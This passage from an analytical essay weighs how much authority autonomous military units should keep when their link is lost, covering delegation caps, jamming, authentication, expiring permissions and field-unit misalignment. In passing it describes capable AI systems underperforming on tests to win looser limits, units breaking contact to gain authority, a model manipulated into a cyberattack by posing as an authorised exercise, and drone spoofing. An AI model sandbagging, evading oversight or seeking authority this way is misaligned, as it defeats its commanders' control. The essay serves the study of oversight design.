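| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The cap is most useful at the intermediate biases in the table. A convoy with a bias of 0.3 hours does worse with full discretion than with a fixed order, so a commander choosing only between those two would give it no discretion. With a cap, it comfortably outperforms the fixed order. At a bias of 0.5 hours, the convoy reaches the cap every time, so discretion has no value.

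Bengt Holmström first studied this problem in 1977 and proved that a single range of permitted choices is best in a setting like this one. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, describe how others extended the result. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano let the bias change with conditions and found that, if it changes steeply enough, offering just two options is better than a range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, allowed for many more kinds of conditions and bias and showed that a range is best when the two sides' aims are close enough.

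Permitting a range of actions can also be a poor choice if only a few situations can arise. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the example of a jury that is too keen to reach a verdict and compromises by convicting on a lesser charge. The judge's instructions limit the verdicts it may reach, so it can't settle on a charge that the evidence doesn't support. Similarly, a commander could let a convoy take the valley road or turn back, but forbid it to wait halfway.

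A cap on detours would not solve all the problems Waller describes. If commanders judge each supply point by whether it ever runs out, whoever runs it will hoard stock and inflate requests. They may also prefer not to report what happened during a communications gap. Better machines can make planning worse, because commanders who trust autonomous delivery may stop preparing for its failure. Waller recommends testing these reactions in wargames and judging each part of the network by how well it serves the whole force. His convoy is hypothetical and he offers no data, but the incentives he describes are familiar from ordinary companies.

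### Where the arithmetic fails

Both calculations assume that errors are moderate and that averages are a fair way to compare them. Suppose discretion gives the rescue boat a 1% chance of ramming a ferry, and planners rate the harm of a collision at 10,000 on the same scale. The expected harm from discretion rises from 12 to 112, and the break-even time from 3 hours to 28. Both results now depend almost entirely on the figure of 10,000, which nobody can measure. Because many good missions don't make up for one massacre, an average can also be the wrong guide when the harm is irreversible.

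Waller makes the related point that a supply ship in the Pacific either arrives or is lost, while supply routes across Europe would probably lose vehicles and capacity gradually. A delegation rule that works in one theatre of war may therefore fail in the other.

The calculations also leave out the option of doing nothing. An old order can be as dangerous as bad local judgement, for example if the order is to strike a building that has since become a hospital. An outdated order is then a reason for the unit to stop, but not in itself a reason to pick another target.

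Nobody knows a new machine's bias exactly, since it may come from its training, its orders or its onboard model. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose bias is uncertain. They find the same cap of 1 − *b* when the bias is known, and suggest that it could represent a limit on spending, authority or the use of tools. When the bias is uncertain, the best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), where *m* is the average bias and *v* is the variance of the bias, provided the possible biases aren't too large. Uncertainty alone is therefore a reason to allow less discretion. If the convoy's bias is equally likely to be zero or 0.4 hours, the average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 48 minutes to about 43.

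Testing each machine before setting its limit may not help, because a capable AI can deliberately do badly in a test. Bergemann and colleagues show that if more capable systems are also less biased, tests can work as well as knowing every system's bias, because a good performance earns a looser limit. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer would want to give them tighter limits, so these systems would gain by hiding their ability. The designer can then do no better than set one limit for all systems.

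The formulas assume that conditions arise by chance, but an enemy can choose them. An enemy that knows a convoy is overcautious can stage small threats along the route to slow it down. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a principal who has to prepare for the worst conditions that could arise. It proves that, in the worst case, no fixed set of permitted choices beats the better of full discretion and a fixed order. With a bias of 0.2 hours, the 48-minute cap has a worst-case loss of 0.04, the same as full discretion, so it neither helps nor hurts against such an enemy.

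Drawing the limits at random helps. For a bias of half an hour, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. He and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to take a fixed action one time in three and otherwise chooses within a range. For the convoy, that would mean a 15-minute detour one time in three and otherwise a free choice between 30 and 60 minutes. This rule reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.19, and the best random rule reduces it to about 0.17. With a bias of 0.2, however, the gain is less than 2% by their formula. Random limits are therefore most useful for units too biased to deserve much discretion anyway, and they work only if the enemy can't find out which limit was drawn. A commander might also struggle to explain to an inquiry why a machine's authority was set at random.

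If the size of the bias is also unknown, the principal should choose the rule that suits the largest bias thought possible, as He and colleagues show.

### Obedience when both sides know something

A unit with discretion will sometimes depart from its orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this is good. In its model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. One robot always obeys, while another uses her orders to estimate what she wants and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

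With a correct model of the person, the ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever she makes mistakes. But in simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant factors was much less harmful. The scouting drone described earlier, which had reason to fly below 60 metres to see a bridge, would have had the more dangerous kind of error if its model left out the families camping nearby.

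As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period while checking whether its model can account for each order. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. Their overall advice is to aim eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but to "err on the side of obedience" until then.

This early result relied on generous assumptions. The robot was trying to do what the person wanted, so it could be mistaken about her wishes but had no bias of its own. Bergemann and colleagues drop that assumption.

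Earlier work on machines that let people switch them off also assumed that the person knew everything the machine knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes that assumption. It shows that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. If each side knows something the other doesn't, always waiting for the person's decision may not be best.

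In their example, an AI assistant has a program for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the program is the old type or the new type, and the user knows whether her computer runs the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running a program that matches the system earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. An old program on a new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, but a new program on an old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always asks and the user can only approve or refuse, they average 1 point. If it runs old programs at once and asks only about new ones, they average 1.75.

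A field unit out of contact is in a similar position, because it can see the road ahead while the controller knows whether the mission is still wanted. The file example suggests that the unit should act alone where a mistake would be mild and ask where it would be serious. However, Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no drawbacks, and a unit without a link can't ask at all. When a mistake would be serious, the closest it can come to asking is to wait until contact returns.

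They also find that giving the person more information can make it best for the machine to defer less. Designers therefore can't assume that the machine will defer more to a better-informed person.

### Which decisions to hand over

Whether a commander should trust a machine, then, depends on the kind of decision being delegated. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is rational to let an agent decide everything only if its values are almost exactly right and its beliefs deserve nearly complete trust. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even when the agent is noticeably misaligned, provided that its better information or abilities make up for it. Herrmann and colleagues also warn about "reach", meaning that a more capable agent gets into situations the person would never have faced. For example, a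 drone free to choose its own route may end up over a village that the planned route avoided.

For each kind of decision, a commander can ask how quickly an order becomes outdated, how biased the unit is likely to be, and whether anyone could undo a mistake.

| Kind of decision | Must the unit decide? | Why | Sensible limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Yes | Obstacles and traffic change within seconds, and the unit can correct most wrong turns | Area, height, length of detour |
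| Protecting itself | Yes, by moving or hiding | Threats develop faster than the controller can reply, and a lost machine is replaceable | No force; a cap on time lost |
| Sensing | Yes | Only the unit knows what is in view, and another look usually does little harm | No signals that break radio silence; no low passes over people |
| Reporting | When to try, but not what to leave out | Only the unit can tell when contact is possible, but commanders rely on its report to check its work | A complete stored record |
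| Spending resources | In part | It can't avoid using fuel, but supplies are hard to recover once handed over | Caps and a reserve for the return |
| Using force | No new choice of target | The harm is irreversible, and waiting is usually possible | Fresh human approval |
| Aborting | Yes | A unit that needs permission to stop can't stop when it is out of contact | Safe places to stop; extra care if lives depend on finishing |

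Navigation is the easiest to delegate. Walton College's *Moving With Less Exposure* describes a supply vehicle that rerouted around a threat and called up an aircraft to cover the delivery, without waiting for a commander. Rerouting is easy to reverse, but calling up the aircraft is a bigger decision because it takes a resource that somebody else may need, so it belongs under spending as well as navigation.

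Even reporting can give the unit power over decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A manager may have the right to decide, but the person who controls the information often has more influence over the outcome. If a field unit chooses which pictures to send over a weak link, it can steer a decision that its commander thinks is entirely human. Commanders should therefore set the selection rules themselves and have the unit keep the pictures it doesn't send.

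Some supply decisions are effectively irreversible even though each step looks routine. Walton College's *Contested Postponement* describes a hypothetical army that spends weeks moving fuel and ammunition to a single forward depot, based on a forecast of where the fighting will be, and then loses it all in minutes. A convoy out of contact could make the same mistake by continuing to deliver to a place the controller has since decided to abandon. A cap on each delivery would not prevent this, so the commander also needs to limit the total that may go to one place without fresh contact.

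People should keep the decision to use force, for two of the reasons that set nuclear weapons apart: nobody can undo a mistake, and waiting is usually possible. Defence against an incoming missile is the hardest exception, because people may also die if the unit waits. Even then, a commander can authorize the unit to shoot only at missiles, not at vehicles or people.

Permission to abort should be broad, but aborting carries risks. Waymo's stationary cars blocked an ambulance, and a robot that abandons a casualty halfway to hospital may do more harm than one that continues. An enemy can also try to trigger an abort, as with a return-to-base rule. The commander can usually accept the loss of a machine or a delivery, but when a patient is on board, the order should specify where the robot may stop and under what conditions.

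## Whether authority should grow, shrink or expire without contact

A commander who has decided what a field unit may do alone must also decide whether those limits should change when the link fails. Armed forces often let subordinates decide more once they lose contact, sometimes through powers that take effect at that moment. Many safety designs for machines do the opposite and remove authority, because nobody can check what the machine is doing.

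A unit's authority can be described as a set of *permissions*. Each permission lets the unit's software take one kind of action, such as changing route, handing over fuel or firing, without new human or central input. Authority can therefore grow in one respect while it shrinks in another.

### The case for more authority

Giving a subordinate more authority when contact is lost gives an enemy less reason to cut the link. If a force stops working when its headquarters goes silent, an enemy will attack the headquarters or its radios first. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, make this case for letting commanders use nuclear weapons without asking the president in certain emergencies. Such advance authority reliably counters an enemy who cuts communications, and it costs almost nothing compared with building a network that could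 survive any attack. It also preserves the chain of command, because the president chooses the conditions beforehand and can retake control when contact returns.

In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) contrasts nuclear forces that "fail safe" when their links are cut, meaning that nobody can fire, with forces that "fail deadly", meaning that whoever holds the weapons can use them. He argues that every nuclear state gives up central control over the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when. Pakistan would probably do so early in a crisis because it fears India would cut its communications. China seems prepared to wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike on its territory. A state with fragile links has to delegate early because it may be unable to later, and a commander sending drones towards a jammer has much the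 same problem.

For conventional war, the Mitchell Institute recommends sharing information as widely as possible across the force but keeping decisions only loosely linked, so that local commanders can keep acting when the network breaks. Some drone makers may already have gone much further with machines. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select, strike and kill without human oversight. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field such systems. Russia is also under pressure to make drones that can operate without contact. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ukraine announced its first confirmed shooting-down of an AI version of the Molniya drone that jamming cannot stop.

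Even human subordinates, who may use more of their commander's authority when out of contact, may never use more than the commander has. According to Air Force Times, the US Air Force told its members that mission command does not let them make decisions "outside of their commander's legal authorities".

Feaver and Geers also think the case is much stronger for defensive weapons, which must be used quickly to work and are less likely to escalate a war if someone fires them wrongly. Their main worry is that an officer who can act without headquarters can also act against its wishes, and can make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below them. The main protection against this is the officer's integrity. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran America's nuclear bombers, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before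 they took off.

### The case for less

A unit that loses its link is cut off from updates and from anyone who might notice that it has gone wrong. It also lacks the conscience and fear of punishment that can restrain people.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that a machine's authority should depend on evidence, which can stop being valid even if the machine hasn't changed. In one example, a trading program has been tested under certain assumptions about the market. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the program should no longer trade freely on its own, and should instead make smaller trades, seek human approval or only give advice. A drone tested with good satellite positioning is in a similar situation when its signal is jammed.

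People also make bad decisions out of contact, and sometimes only chance stops them. When the captain of the submarine B-59 called for the nuclear torpedo, a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking his way down the conning tower's narrow stairway. In the National Security Archive's account, the delay gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and to call the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Software that passes an order to a weapon in milliseconds would leave no time for this kind of intervention.

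The arguments for expanding and for reducing a machine's authority when it loses contact are largely compatible, because they are strongest for different permissions. A truck that has lost contact with its controller needs more freedom to choose a road, since nobody else will warn it of a fallen bridge. But losing contact is no reason to let it fire at anything, because it has lost a source of information without gaining another.

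### What an enemy can do with either rule

If permissions change whenever the link fails, an enemy with a jammer can change them on purpose.

If drones lose permission to attack when they lose contact, an enemy can protect a target, such as a bridge, by placing a jammer beside it. The jammer may not need much power against cheap drones. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that modest interference can push commercial multi-rotor drones into their failsafe modes.

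Widening a machine's authority when it loses contact can fail in a worse way. If a drone may choose its own targets after a minute out of contact, an enemy can decide where that minute starts by jamming the link. The enemy could pick a crowded road or the border of a neutral country. Nobody would have approved an attack in that place on that day, because the drone's commander approved only the general rule. Such a rule could also lead a badly designed unit to break contact to gain authority.

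In 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that it may have captured by exploiting the drone's lost-link behaviour. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that his colleagues had jammed the drone's communications to "force the bird into autopilot". He said they then sent false satellite signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Outside specialists found the engineer's account plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

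If the account is true, jamming the link was only the first step. It cut off the pilot, who might have noticed that the drone was going the wrong way, and left the drone following a routine that the Iranians could predict.

A commander can't stop an enemy from jamming, but can limit what a machine may do when jammed. If losing the link only ever gives the machine harmless permissions, such as choosing another road, the enemy gains little by jamming it. Loss of contact alone should never authorize anything more dangerous. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, built for nuclear retaliation, required more than a loss of contact.

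### Permissions tied to evidence

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, set out a more detailed scheme in an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He starts with a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it waits for a target. Its link drops, its satellite positioning becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so its software correctly gives up permission to attack. Then the target comes into clear view for a few seconds, or the link briefly returns. Oktenli asks what conditions should be met before the weapon regains permission.

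He proposes that authority should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Designers would first list the evidence that each kind of action requires. Navigating might need only a working position estimate. An attack might need healthy sensors, agreement between different kinds of sensor, a recent identification of the target and a check against a map of protected sites. Lawyers and commanders would review the list before anyone used the weapon.

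If a required piece of evidence fails, the permission that depends on it ends at once. To restore it, the weapon needs evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some combination. Oktenli wants the rule to vary with the situation. A short-range defence facing a mass attack may have to regain permission quickly, whereas a munition near civilians should regain it slowly.

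The restored permission is also tied to the evidence that justified it, so it ends if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon acts. Shajari proposes a similar check using version numbers. For example, a trading program gets approval for an order under version 41 of its authority, and the order waits in a queue. Meanwhile, new evidence reduces the program's trading limit, which creates version 42. A gate at the last step then blocks the old order, even though it was valid when the program placed it.

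The slow recovery is meant to prevent what Oktenli calls "permission flapping", in which a weapon repeatedly gains and loses a permission because its evidence hovers around a threshold. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that a system that switches too quickly between modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable by itself. The usual remedy in control engineering is *hysteresis*, which means requiring stronger evidence to reverse a decision than to keep it. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids switching constantly around a single temperature.

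Suppose a jammer transmits for two seconds in every ten. If a unit regains a permission after one second without jamming, it will gain and lose that permission six times a minute, at times the enemy chooses. Requiring thirty seconds without jamming prevents this switching, but the unit won't regain the permission while the jamming pattern continues.

But the slow rule also makes it easier to keep a unit restrained. Under this rule, a two-second burst every thirty seconds works as well as continuous jamming, though the jammer transmits only 7% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate. He uses this to argue against recovering too fast, but it is also a reason not to recover too slowly.

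### A test of narrowing fast and recovering slowly

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule of this general kind. At each step, the software combines trust in the agent, the stability of its operation and the risk around it into one score, which corresponds to one of six levels of authority. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent's authority falls at once to the level the new score supports. The agent needs three good readings in a row to rise one level.

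In 100 simulated histories where conditions suddenly got worse and later improved, the rule reduced authority immediately, while a symmetric rule that needed three readings in either direction took two steps longer. The first rule also began restoring authority sooner, after about 11 steps instead of 17. Restoring it sooner had a drawback, since 56% of the first rule's increases during the recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% under the symmetric rule.

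When Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 steps, the rule reduced authority only in the four histories that still contained one large drop. On average, agents held more authority than their scores supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the bad period, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule.

This happened because the software compared each score with the one before it, so a slow decline never triggered the rule, however far the score fell. An enemy could exploit this by increasing interference gradually. Oktenli's version should avoid the flaw if designers state each requirement as a fixed minimum, because the permission would then end when the evidence fell below that minimum, however slowly. The simulation used abstract levels with no real actions attached, so it is good evidence about the logic of such rules but very little about any actual machine.

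Oktenli has built a simulated version of the recovery step, described in *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026). The software calculates a recovery score from five kinds of evidence, including the trend in sensor reliability, confirmation from operators and the time since the machine lost its authority. The machine then regains authority in up to four phases. The software has been through more than 27,000 simulated trials, but the report lists important gaps, including the lack of proof that a machine cannot bypass the mechanism and the lack of tests with real hardware in the loop.

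### Does narrowing create a safe zone?

Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and be safe. He replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. He would instead give the weapon a useful minimum of functions. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, watch, track what it has found, relay data or move to a better position. Some kinds of target could stay eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would need outside confirmation.

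The first part of this reply is right. Jamming does not make a target more likely to be the correct one. The useful minimum also makes the safe zone less valuable, because a drone that can still watch a convoy can report it later, and people can then decide what to do.

This reply still relies on letting the machine attack without contact. A convoy that drones can watch but not attack will usually get through, so preventing the safe zone depends on the exception for targets that several sensors confirm. The outcome then depends on how well the machine recognises those targets when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Several sensors may identify a vehicle as a military truck without detecting that its crew has surrendered.

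The safe zone is at least expensive to maintain. Russia has placed a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant along supply roads to cut Ukrainian drones off from Starlink. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink* (2026) quotes an estimate of $1.5 million for one system, which could cover perhaps 20 square kilometres. That is a circle about 5 kilometres across, so protecting 100 kilometres of road would take about 20 systems and cost $30 million. The jammers are also easy to find because they transmit so powerfully, and one Ukrainian regiment recently hit two of them.

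The physics in the Euromaidan Press article is not in doubt, because a jammer has to transmit, though the outlet is Ukrainian and its tone is triumphant. The article also says that the Hornet drone finds targets with onboard AI and that its human operator only has to approve them. A drone like this needs contact only for a moment, not for its whole flight. That shrinks the safe zone while leaving the final decision to a human.

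Commanders who narrow a machine's authority will still miss attacks that a person would have approved, and some of their own soldiers may die as a result. That loss is serious, but commanders can estimate it and plan around it with other weapons. It is much harder to plan for a machine that attacks the wrong people where nobody can stop it.

### Approval set by the stakes

In June 2026 Oktenli had published a related proposal, also at the Modern War Institute, in which the need for human approval depends on how much harm an action could do. A machine could collect more sensor data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. Before any high-stakes action, the machine would pause for a fixed time and abort if approval had not come by the end of the pause.

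This reverses the usual arrangement for supervised weapons, in which the machine acts unless somebody objects. Oktenli argues that if a machine can finish an action before a person can intervene, nobody really authorised it. He also wants a mechanism outside the AI model to check permissions. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise and then used it against about thirty organisations. A separate check is much harder to deceive in this way because it never reads the attackers' messages.

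The June proposal focuses on how bad a mistake would be, and the August one on how good the evidence is. A commander needs to consider both. An irreversible act remains irreversible even when the evidence is excellent, and a low-stakes action such as moving to another hill can still go wrong if the machine can't determine its location.

The stakes rule becomes stricter when a machine loses its link. Oktenli allows a machine four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. A machine out of contact can't hand over a decision, so it must hold or abort when the stakes are high, which is close to the US rule on lost communications. The stakes rule also depends on the machine judging the stakes correctly, and a drone that can't see a school behind the warehouse it is targeting will underestimate the stakes of the strike.

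Oktenli also acknowledges that a series of harmless steps can add up to serious harm. A drone could pass a check on each action while moving closer to a village, then lower, then into a position where its presence caused a panic. The limits on area, height and total time described earlier help because they apply to the whole mission.

### Orders that outlive the war

Narrower permissions limit what a unit does while it follows an order. They do not tell it that the order should have ended.

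Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda of the Japanese army reached the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, his commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, ordered him to fight on, never to surrender and not to take his own life. Taniguchi told him it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens we’ll come back for you". Japan surrendered the following August. In October Onoda saw a leaflet announcing the surrender and dismissed it as a fake. He held out until March 1974, and he and his companions killed about 30 islanders.

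The Japanese searched for him at least four times, according to the Independent's *Hiroo Onoda*, with relatives appealing to him over loudspeakers and aircraft dropping leaflets. Onoda later explained that the leaflets were full of mistakes, "so I judged it was a plot by the Americans". His book *No Surrender* describes how he convinced his three companions of this too, according to *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. In February 1974 a young traveller, Norio Suzuki, found him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*, the Japanese government then flew Taniguchi to the island to deliver the surrender order in person, and Onoda obeyed.

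Onoda was loyal and in some ways careful. He was right that an enemy might forge a surrender leaflet. But his order had no end date, and nobody had told him how to recognise a real recall. The only ending Taniguchi had promised was that Onoda's own side would come back for him, and he finally surrendered when it did.

James Waddell, captain of the Confederate raider CSS Shenandoah, was more open to news, but he also kept fighting too long. He was hunting American whaling ships in the Pacific when Robert E. Lee surrendered his army in April 1865. In June Waddell found newspapers on a captured ship. They reported the surrender, but they also carried a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on. Waddell kept raiding and took more than 20 whaling ships in the Bering Sea late that month. On 2 August he learned from a British ship out of San Francisco that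 the war was over. He stowed his guns and sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered in November.

Waddell's mistake is easier to excuse than Onoda's, because both reports had been true when the newspapers printed them. He was following an outdated order and had no way to check it. By June the government that had given the order no longer existed, so it could not have recalled him even with perfect communications.

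### Telling a true recall from a false one

A unit that obeys every recall is easy to defeat, since an enemy can send a fake one. If the unit applies stricter checks, it will start to reject genuine recalls too.

Suppose a unit judges recalls by how plausible they look, as Onoda did, and the enemy sends nine false recalls for every true one. If the unit accepts 90% of the true recalls and 10% of the false ones, half of the recalls it accepts are false. If it becomes stricter, it might accept 1% of the false recalls but only 50% of the true ones. About 85% of the recalls it accepts would then be genuine, but it would ignore half of its commander's attempts to stop it. Sharper judgement would improve both figures, but as long as the unit relies on appearances, rejecting more forgeries will tend to mean rejecting more true recalls.

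*Authentication* avoids most of this trade-off by giving the unit something besides plausibility to check. In the simplest form, the commander and the unit share a secret, and the commander uses it to calculate a short code from each message. The unit repeats the calculation and compares the results. An enemy who lacks the secret cannot produce the right code, and a code copied from one message won't match a different message.

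An enemy who captures a machine and extracts its shared secret can forge orders. Digital signatures prevent this by using two related keys. The commander signs orders with a private key that stays at headquarters, and each machine carries only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

An enemy can still record a genuine message and send it again later, which is called a replay. An old recall could call off a new mission, and an old renewal could extend one that should have ended. The usual defence is to include a number that rises with each message, so the unit can reject any message whose number it has already seen.

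Signatures make messages take longer to send over a weak link. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026) compares a 123-byte sensor report with an older kind of signature to a 3,428-byte report with a new one designed to resist quantum computers. At 9,600 bits a second, a typical speed for long-range radio, the first takes about a tenth of a second to send and the second almost three seconds. Campbell would therefore save the long signatures for important messages and use short codes for routine ones. A recall is important, but the link may return for only two seconds, which is too short to send a report of the larger size at that speed.

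Authentication proves that the sender holds the key, but not that the officer is acting freely, that the key hasn't been stolen or that the order is wise. It also can't help if a message never arrives. Even when contact returns, it may be brief. Feaver and Geers doubt that a president could easily take back nuclear authority in a fast-moving crisis, and they warn that if links to several officials fail and recover in turn, there may be "multiple presidents" giving orders. A fleet has the same problem if two controllers each believe they are in charge. Signatures alone won't settle which one to obey, because both sets of orders would be genuine.

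Some orders to a unit can require more proof than others. Wrongly obeying a recall usually wastes a mission, while wrongly obeying an order to attack may kill people. It would make sense to let any one of several officers stop a unit, but to require two of them to widen its authority.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

A commander can also give a unit authority that expires unless a message renews it. Engineers often call this a lease. A lease would have ended Onoda's war and Waddell's, because it expires even if the enemy blocks every recall or nobody is left to send one.

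International law has required something like this of a very simple autonomous weapon for over a century. A drifting contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, and whoever released it cannot call it back. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to promise to convert them as soon as possible.

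The amended mines protocol of 1996, part of a UN convention on conventional weapons, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may stay active. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as an essential battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A separate 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether for its member states.

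The protocol requires a second mechanism that works differently, in case the first fails. An aircraft that runs out of fuel has such a backup, but a solar-powered sensor may not. The 1907 limit runs from the loss of control, and the 1996 limit runs from when the mine is laid. For a machine, a limit that runs from the last contact lets the controller extend a mission that is going well. Starting the limit at launch is stricter, because nobody can keep extending it out of habit.

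Campbell has designed a schedule that reduces a field unit's authority as time passes since its last successful check-in. For the first 24 hours, the unit keeps all the authority that its commanders approved in advance. For the next 24, it may sense, classify and report, but may no longer recommend attacks. After 48 hours it only listens, watches and reports its status, and after 72 it only protects itself and runs a beacon. Commanders, lawyers and safety officers would all sign the rules before the mission, and the unit could never change them while out of contact.

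Nobody has built or tested the schedule, and its times would have to be adjusted to suit each machine. A sensor that sits in a field for a month might reasonably keep full authority for a day, but a drone whose battery lasts an hour would run out of power before the first step. Elapsed time is also only a rough guide to risk, since a great deal can change in ten minutes of battle while nothing may change in a week on a quiet border.

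### One boat, from lost link to expiry

Suppose an uncrewed boat sets out to watch a strait and deliver fuel to a small garrison on an island. It may fire its gun only with a person's fresh approval. Each of its other permissions expires a set time after the controller's last signed renewal.

| Time since last renewal | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The link fails | The boat can no longer get approval to fire, so the gun stays locked. It may now change its route through the strait without asking |
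| 40 minutes | The radio picks up a signal for ten seconds, but no renewal | Nothing; the clock keeps running |
| 2 hours | A correctly signed renewal arrives with a number the boat has already seen | The boat rejects it as a replay |
| 6 hours | Permission to deliver lapses | The boat keeps the fuel and goes on watching |
| 24 hours | Permission to watch lapses | The boat uses its reserve to sail to an agreed meeting point |
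| 30 hours | The mission expires | The boat anchors at the meeting point, shows its lights and waits for someone to collect it |

The time limits differ because some permissions do more harm than others once they are out of date. Watching a strait for longer than necessary does little harm, but delivering fuel to an island after its garrison has left could supply the enemy.

The six-hour limit comes from a rough calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 3% chance each hour that the garrison leaves, and that losing the fuel to the enemy would be five times as bad as a successful delivery would be good. The delivery is worth attempting only while the chance the garrison has left is below one in six, which is true for about six hours. If losing the fuel were 20 times as bad, the limit would be a little over an hour and a half. If the loss and the delivery mattered equally, it would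 be almost 23 hours.

The calculation also shows the drawback of expiry. At six hours, the chance that the garrison is there and waiting is still five in six. The boat will usually be turning away from people who need its fuel, perhaps within sight of the jetty, to avoid a larger loss in the one case in six when the garrison is not there. An enemy who learns the limit can stop the delivery just by jamming communications for six hours.

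The commander could reduce this drawback by letting the garrison renew the permission with its own key and a short-range signal as the boat approaches. The garrison's signal would also be better evidence than anything the distant controller could send, though this method would fail if the enemy had captured the key.

Longer limits cut short fewer useful missions but leave more time for an outdated order to do damage, and no limit prevents harm done before it expires. If the controller's software renews every boat's authority once a minute without anyone considering whether the mission still makes sense, a renewal shows only that the link was working. Renewals should therefore come from a person, or at least a process, that has checked whether the reason for the mission still holds.

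The expiry scheme also depends on the unit's clock. An enemy who captures a unit could set its clock back to restore expired authority, and a flat battery could reset it to a date decades ago. Campbell would have the unit treat any time earlier than the start of its mission as a sign of tampering and give up all its authority. Hardware that the unit's AI cannot alter would protect the clock and the expiry rules. A machine without such hardware would have only minimal authority from the start and would need human approval for anything consequential.

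## How a field unit can be misaligned under a sound controller

Locked hardware and time limits restrict what a field unit can do, but the unit must still choose among the remaining actions. A central controller is sound if it pursues what its commanders want. Even when a sound controller gives a clear order, the unit may pursue something else, because it is a separate system with its own training and incentives.

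Even under a sound controller, a field unit can be misaligned for four reasons. It may run a different model from the controller's, treat its part of the mission as the whole, behave differently in conditions nobody prepared it for, or score better on its objective when nobody can reach it. While the link works, the controller's corrections can hide all of these problems, so a unit may look well aligned until it first has to act alone.

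### A smaller, altered model

In Scout AI's demonstration, a large model planned the strike and models about a tenth of its size carried it out. According to TechSpot, the company retrains general-purpose AI models to plan missions and recognise objects, and its chief executive, Colby Adcock, calls the result "a warfighter". TechSpot does not report whether the company removed any of the models' original restraints. Scout AI says its safeguards follow US defence rules and the Geneva Conventions.

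An armed force would have to remove some of a model's restraints, since a model that refused to discuss any attack could not help plan one. But retraining the model to remove them may also weaken restraints the force wanted to keep, such as a refusal to fire on people who are surrendering.

Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit it on a drone. The usual method is *quantisation*, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but about 5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

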